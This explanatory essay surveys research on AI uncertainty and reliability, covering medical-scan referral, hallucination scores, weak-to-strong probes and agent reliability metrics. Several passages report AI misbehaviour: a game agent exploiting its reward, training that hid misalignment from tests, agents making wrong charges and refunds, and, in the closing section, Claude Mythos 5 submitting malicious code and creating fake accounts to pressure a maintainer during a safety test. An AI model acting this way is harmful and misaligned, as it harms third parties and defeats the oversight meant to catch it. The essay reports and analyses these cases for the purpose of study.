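On American scans, the half that the ordinary network referred contained about 82% of its errors. On Indian scans, it contained about 55%, compared with the 50% expected for a random half. The figure for Indian scans was about 70% for the ensemble and 75% for mean-field inference, a simple Bayesian method that gives each parameter its own independent bell curve.

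Band and colleagues reach a harsher conclusion, that using most methods' uncertainty to choose which Indian scans to refer was no better than choosing at random. They base this on the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random diseased scan above a random healthy one. For the ordinary network, the AUC fell from 92% to 55% after 70% of the scans had gone to the doctor. The AUC is a severe measure here because the errors left after referral are the ones the model was most confident about, and these distort the ranking most. By error rate, most methods still gained something from referring half the scans, but a clinic would get much less from its doctors' time than the American results had suggested.

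The usual checks did not reveal this. Before any referral, every method had a higher AUC on the Indian scans than on the American ones. Nearly all met the British National Health Service's minimum standard for automated screening on the Indian scans, while only the dropout methods met it on the American scans. A hospital that relied on that standard could have approved a system whose warnings barely worked. This is probably the most useful finding in Rudner's experimental work, because a hospital can act on it by testing referral on its own patients before trusting the warnings.

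The benchmark also tests Rudner's own method. Rudner and colleagues reported that only Monte Carlo dropout outperformed the function-space prior at diagnosing retinopathy. In the benchmark, its AUC on Indian scans fell to 77% when 70% were referred, compared with 93% for mean-field inference. No method was consistently best on the Indian scans, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of how a method will do on another.

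All of these networks used ResNet-50, a standard image model of the time. In 2022 a team that included Rudner extended the benchmark's code to vision transformers, a newer type of network, pretrained on a much larger image collection. The error rates are therefore out of date, but a hospital with a newer model would still need to run the same test.

### Measuring how far answers spread

Unlike a retina classifier, which gives one of two answers, a language model asked for a biography writes hundreds of words, some true and some false, and gives no single probability that the text is correct. Checking every claim against a reference works but is slow and expensive.

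In *Embedding Trust*, Bhardwaj, Kempe and Rudner (2026) propose a signal that takes less computation. They ask a model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ. The answers should be similar if the model has learned the subject and diverge if it is making things up. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. Scaling every vector to length one places it on the surface of a sphere, so only its direction matters.

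For N answers, they build an N × N table of the cosines of the angles between every pair of vectors and divide it by N. The eigenvalues of this table, λ_1 to λ_N, sum to one and show how evenly the answers spread over different directions. The semantic isotropy score is

I = −(λ_1 log λ_1 + … + λ_N log λ_N) / log N

The score is 0 if all the answers point the same way and 1 if they are all at right angles. With two answers and a cosine of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, and the score is 0.29. If the cosine drops to 0.5, the score rises to 0.81. A lower score is meant to indicate a more trustworthy set of answers.

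The team tested the score on 1,000 trivia topics, 182 biographies and 509 books. Three fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 3.5 Mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, wrote 10 to 20 answers of about 500 words on each topic, although GPT-4.1 Mini did not write about the books. GPT-4.1 Mini then measured how much of each answer was true by splitting it into segments and checking them against a reference text from Wikipedia. Its judgments agreed with majority votes from other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, between 76% and 91% of the time, so the measure of truth is somewhat noisy.

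They then calculated R², the share of the variation in factual accuracy between topics that a score can explain. They compared semantic isotropy with eight existing measures, including semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, and LUQ-Atomic, which checks whether the individual claims in one answer agree with the other answers. The table shows the results with Nomic v1, a small embedding model:

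| Topics | Model that wrote the answers | Best existing measure | Semantic isotropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Trivia | Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Trivia | GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Biographies | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Biographies | Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Biographies | GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Books | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Books | Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.33 | 0.34 |

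Semantic isotropy performs best in every row, though only slightly in the last. Excluding the time to generate the answers, it scored 20 of them in 1.8 seconds, while LUQ-Atomic took about 300. Using six to eight answers worked nearly as well as using ten. When the team graded the biographies with FactScore, an older and more detailed method, its R² for Llama rose to 0.74, compared with 0.66 for LUQ-Atomic.

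*Embedding Trust* and an accompanying blog post of the same title also claim that the score beats every existing measure whichever embedding model is used, but the paper's full results contradict this. On Llama's trivia answers, the score had an R² of 0.00 with the largest Qwen 3 embedding model, below the 0.09 of simple perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. On GPT-4.1 Mini's trivia answers, R² was also about zero with several well-known embedding models. A developer would need to test embedding models on the task at hand, which takes labeled examples that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

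A deeper weakness is that answers can agree and all be false. If a model has learned the wrong birthplace for a politician, it may repeat the mistake in all ten biographies, and the score will be low. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no useful signal when false answers are consistent, and that it would also fail on a model deliberately trained on false material. They expect the hallucinations it misses to be "exceedingly rare" in long answers, but do not measure how often they occur. They propose using the score as a first pass and checking individual claims where needed. That is sensible when answers disagree, but consistent errors would score low and so might never be checked individually.

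A related problem is that GPT-4.1 Mini writes in a polished, uniform style even when it is wrong, which keeps its answers close together. The researchers think this helps explain the poor trivia results, along with possible quirks of the dataset. The method worked much better on the model's biographies, so greater capability does not necessarily defeat it. But all three models are far behind today's best, and these experiments cannot show how the score would work on the best models.

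The score also applies to a whole set of answers, so it cannot identify which sentence is false. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of hallucination: ignoring a supplied document, inventing things that do not exist, and getting the details of real things wrong. It argues that each kind leaves a different geometric pattern in the embeddings. A single measure of spread may therefore catch some kinds better than others.

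## How reliability bears on alignment and oversight

A confidence score helps people judge whether a model's answer is correct, while alignment concerns whether a system's behavior matches what people want from it. Rudner addresses alignment most directly in the 2021 CSET brief on specification, which he also wrote with Toner.

### Exact instructions, unwanted results

To train a model, designers need an objective, a mathematical score of its performance, which usually has to simplify what they want. Rudner and Toner distinguish three levels of specification. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, such as a robot that moves a mug across a room quickly without breaking anything. The design specification is the score the designer writes down, which might reward the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalize it for being slow. The revealed specification is what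 the robot does in practice.

The three can differ greatly. In a boat-racing video game, a program learned to earn the most points by looping endlessly in a harbor and repeatedly setting itself on fire, without finishing the race. Engineers usually catch such obvious failures before release. Rudner and Toner worry more about subtle ones that appear only after long use or at large scale. Amazon built a tool to rate job applicants and trained it on the resumes of people it had already hired. The tool learned to give lower ratings to resumes with phrases like "women's chess club captain," and the engineers took several months to discover this.

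Better calibration would not have fixed the Amazon tool. Researchers measure calibration against the labels in the data, and these labels recorded whom Amazon had hired. If the tool had given each applicant a probability of being hired under the old practice, and Amazon would have hired 80% of those the tool scored at 80%, the tool would have been perfectly calibrated and still unfair to women. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would not have helped either, because the new resumes looked much like the old ones.

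Rudner and Toner do describe one way in which uncertainty could help with specification. In an approach called inverse reward design, a system treats its written objective as only one piece of evidence about what is good. Take a delivery robot that earns points for speed, and whose designer never thought about flower beds. Cutting across one would gain it 10 points, so a robot that takes the objective literally will do it. A more cautious robot might put a 50% chance on the designer not minding and a 50% chance on the shortcut costing 100 points. The expected value is then

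0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45

and the robot goes around. According to Rudner and Toner, this approach has led to systems that avoid risks and seek correction more often, because their uncertainty about the goal keeps them from acting confidently in unfamiliar situations.

Rudner himself makes this direct link between uncertainty and alignment. But uncertainty about a goal is harder to check than uncertainty about an answer. A hospital can compare a diagnosis with later tests, but there is usually no dataset of what designers would have wanted in cases they never considered. The robot is also cautious only because someone included damage to flower beds among the possibilities. Rudner and Toner note that existing methods for avoiding misspecification are hard to implement or too costly for many uses, and offer no guarantees.

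They also write that a close match between the ideal and the revealed specification is "necessary but not sufficient" for trustworthy AI. A system with a good objective can still fail for unrelated reasons, or its designer may be malicious. On this view, reliability research and alignment research address different failures, and progress on one doesn't make the other unnecessary.

### Predicting a stronger model's mistakes

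Some alignment researchers work on scalable oversight, ways for people or weaker models to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The clearest technical link to Rudner's work is *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yang et al., 2026), in which he and three colleagues tested whether a small model can be used to predict when a stronger one will answer correctly.

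The method works without access to the stronger model's internals. Researchers first ask the stronger model a set of questions and grade its answers. They then run the same questions through a small open model and save its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each question. They train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these embeddings whether the stronger model answered correctly. For a new question, the probe estimates the probability of a correct answer without the repeated answers from the stronger model that semantic isotropy requires.

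The team tested fifteen small models as predictors of whether two stronger models would answer questions correctly, using six benchmarks. With embeddings from Llama 3 8B, the probe had an AUC of 83.4% at separating the questions the stronger model got right from those it got wrong on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, its AUC was only 64.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the stronger model answered only the questions that the probe rated highly, its accuracy rose by up to 17.9%.

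Larger predictors were not reliably better. How closely the small model's representations of questions corresponded to what the stronger model got right mattered more. The signal persisted across different settings for generating answers, but it was weaker on reasoning-heavy benchmarks such as SuperGPQA. A probe also did poorly on datasets other than the one it was trained on.

An earlier workshop version, *Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), claimed that small models could predict a frontier model's correctness "with high accuracy." The 2026 paper more cautiously recommends the probes for questions like those in the training data and offers the results as a baseline for studying scalable oversight.

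The probe is rightly called a baseline because it uses only the question, so it would give the same score to an honest answer and a deliberately false one. It also needs graded answers, which are easy to get for trivia, but scalable oversight matters most for tasks that people cannot grade. Supervisors could train a probe on easier tasks and apply it to harder ones, but this requires transfer between datasets, where the method did poorly. For now, the probe is useful as a filter that takes little compute and picks out questions for a person to check.

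A weaker model can help judge whether a stronger model's answers are correct. When GPT-4 did not reveal its output probabilities, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, substituted those of a different and often weaker model. On 9 of 12 datasets, these were a better guide to correctness than the confidence the original model stated. This is probably in part because some questions are hard for almost every model. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) provides evidence for this explanation. It compared a model's judgment of its own answers, averaged over 20 attempts, with a simple outside classifier that worked from text. The classifier did as well or better on three of six benchmarks. If difficulty is shared across models in this way, a small supervisor without access to the larger model's internals loses less than one might expect,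 at least for judging difficulty.

### Where a model's uncertainty comes from

A model's internals may hold information that its answers do not. In *SCIURus*, a paper Rudner co-wrote, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) used interpretability methods, which trace how a network computes its output, to find where a language model's uncertainty arises. They proposed that the same components, rather than separate ones, produce both the model's answer and its confidence in that answer.

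They studied eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. For each question they generated 32 answers and recorded the share that were correct. Then they trained a probe to predict that share from the activity in the model's last layer just before it answered.

Next they damaged the models and watched what happened to the answer and the probe. In one experiment, they blanked out the subject of a question, such as the name of a politician, and then restored the original activity at one location at a time. If the answer and the confidence come from the same place, each restoration should repair both by the same proportion:

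(m_restored − m_damaged) / (m_clean − m_damaged) = (p_restored − p_damaged) / (p_clean − p_damaged)

Here m is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and p is the probe's output. Suppose the damage cuts m from 0.9 to 0.1 and p from 0.8 to 0.2. A restoration that brings p halfway back, to 0.5, should also bring m halfway back, to 0.5.

On 100 factual questions, this rule explained more than 60% of the variation in m for most of the models. In a second experiment, the team switched off whole layers one at a time. Changes in the probe's output explained a median of 33% of the variation in accuracy, which was weaker but still better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. A third test, which switched off random groups of components, gave results in the same direction in all but one case.

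In one of the exceptions, a model asked who owns Google Street View became more certain but less accurate when the team restored the word "Google" in the question. The team suggests that some models have components that discourage copying words from the question.

A more important limit for safety is that the first experiment left out questions on which the model gave the correct answer a probability of 5% or less, because the test would have meant little with almost no correct answer to trace. But those questions include confident mistakes, where people most need a warning. In some of these cases, Teplica and colleagues found signs that the probe was following the path of the model's wrong answer. Shared components are worrying here because a false memory could produce both the error and the confidence in it.

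Teplica and colleagues suggest that interpretable uncertainty could help detect deception and elicit latent knowledge, which is what a model has learned but its answers do not reveal. They did not test either use. Their experiments mostly involved factual recall, and a probe trained on honest mistakes might not detect a deliberate lie.

Interest in examining models' internal states has grown since then, partly because their written reasoning has become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Supervisors who read only the text could therefore miss more. *U-Space* (2026) introduces a method for mapping a model's uncertainty word by word from its internal states. It also reports that answer length is strongly associated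 with both uncertainty scores and correctness, so a score may predict correctness partly because it reflects length.

Tools like these raise the question of what counts as evidence that they work. Rudner, Mina Narayanan and Christian Schoeberl studied a version of this question in *Putting Explainable AI to the Test*, a 2025 CSET report on research into recommendation systems, which often explain their suggestions to users. They found that researchers did not clearly distinguish explainability from interpretability and evaluated them in five ways, including case studies, surveys and trials in operation. Researchers tested whether systems met their builders' specifications much more often than they tested whether systems worked as intended in the real world. In *Key Takeaways from "Putting Explainable AI to the Test"*, CSET advises policymakers to invest in evaluation standards and in people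 who can judge the evaluations.

*SCIURus* and the work on weak-to-strong probes both measured how well a signal matches a model's accuracy. Neither tested whether a supervisor who sees the signal makes better decisions, which the retinopathy benchmark was at least an attempt to simulate.

### Agents that act on their own answers

A chatbot's wrong answer does damage only if someone relies on it, but an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools, can issue a refund or delete a file before anyone checks. In April 2026 Rudner became chief scientist of Vijil, where he plans to study topics including how agents fail, the robustness of groups of agents, and scalable oversight of frontier models. In the announcement, he contrasted the enormous investment in AI capabilities with "relatively meager attention" to the metrics and mechanisms for governing them. He called for "tools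 that help us understand when AI agents fail, why they fail," and how to prevent it. Vijil sells a platform that tests agents and enforces rules on them, so he now has a commercial interest in that view.

There is independent evidence for it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The Princeton team used 165 general-assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another, τ-bench. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. They also asked each agent to rate its confidence after it finished. Twelve metrics cover four aspects of reliability:

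| Aspect | What the metrics measure | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, steps and cost | Still low, and smaller models often match or beat larger ones |
| Robustness | Whether performance holds up when tools fail, formats change or instructions are reworded | Most models cope with failed tools and new formats, but many still stumble over rewording |
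| Predictability | Whether stated confidence is calibrated and separates successes from failures | Calibration has improved noticeably; separation has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | Newer models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

Overall reliability rose only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

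The consistency metric shows why accuracy alone is not enough. If an agent succeeds on a task in a fraction p of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Two agents might both be right 80% of the time. The first always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so its consistency is 1. The second succeeds in four of five runs on every task, so its consistency is only 0.36. A company could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but this wouldn't work with the second because it can fail at any task.

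The mixed result on predictability matters most for Rudner's program. A model that succeeds on 72% of tasks and reports 72% confidence on every one is well calibrated, but its confidence scores are useless for choosing which cases to check. On GAIA, the confidence scores of some of the newest models distinguished successes from failures less well than those of earlier models, so better calibration has not reliably produced better warnings of failure.

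Rabanser and colleagues intend their metrics to be independent of accuracy, but do not fully succeed. They summarize predictability with the Brier score, which they define as one minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. An agent that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence scores 0.76, while one that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% scores 0.91, even though both are perfectly calibrated and neither can pick out its own mistakes. A developer could present that increase as progress on safety when the agent has only become more capable. Consistency can fall as capability rises, because an agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time drops from 1 to 0. The separate results are therefore a better guide than the overall score.

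Tests can also be unreliable. An earlier audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so the Princeton team kept only the other 26. Agents looked better calibrated on those tasks, because an agent that solves a task but is marked wrong due to an error in the answer key appears overconfident.

The newest models in the study include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and their developers have both released stronger ones since. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review from September, builds on the Princeton categories and adds recoverability and governability for agents that act on the outside world or keep memories. Its checklist is wider, but the Princeton results remain the more useful evidence on whether agents are improving.

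### Reliable behavior and good goals

Reliability can matter for safety without any connection to alignment. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a research agenda from the same year as Rudner and Toner's overview, uses the 2010 Flash Crash to argue for robustness. Automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market conditions and set off a feedback loop that wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. Like Rudner's work, the agenda addresses rare and unforeseen events. The crash also shows how systems can make each other's mistakes worse, which a confidence score on any one system's output might not reveal.

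The stronger claim, that reliability research also bears on alignment, assumes that good behavior is something a model has to generalize. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly," and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Anthropic had reported in May 2026, for example, that training a model on situations like those in a misalignment test improved its results on the test but not on separate audits. The researchers considered such training risky because it made misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

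This closely resembles the retina scan problem, where a model passed the standard check but its warnings failed on patients in another country. In both cases, a good result on familiar material gave false reassurance about new material. Rudner and Toner's advice to test systems under changed conditions therefore applies to alignment too, though this is an inference from their work.

The remedies have less in common. In Anthropic's experiments, the training that generalized well used documents about the principles Claude is meant to follow, stories of AIs behaving admirably, and conversations in which Claude advised people facing ethical dilemmas. None of this training is a form of uncertainty quantification. Reliability research can help show that alignment training has failed to generalize, but there is little evidence so far that its methods would make the training generalize better.

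Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent could score well on their own metrics for consistency, robustness and calibration while working toward something its user does not want. Greater reliability could even make such an agent more dangerous, because it would pursue the wrong goal more competently.

A model that correctly judges an action harmful may still take it. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar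 results in models from other companies.

Part of this looks like a reliability failure. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated, and better-calibrated uncertainty might have stopped it. But the direct answers suggest that it could already recognize the harm in many cases. In those cases, a more accurate estimate would not have been enough unless a person or a separate safeguard acted on it.
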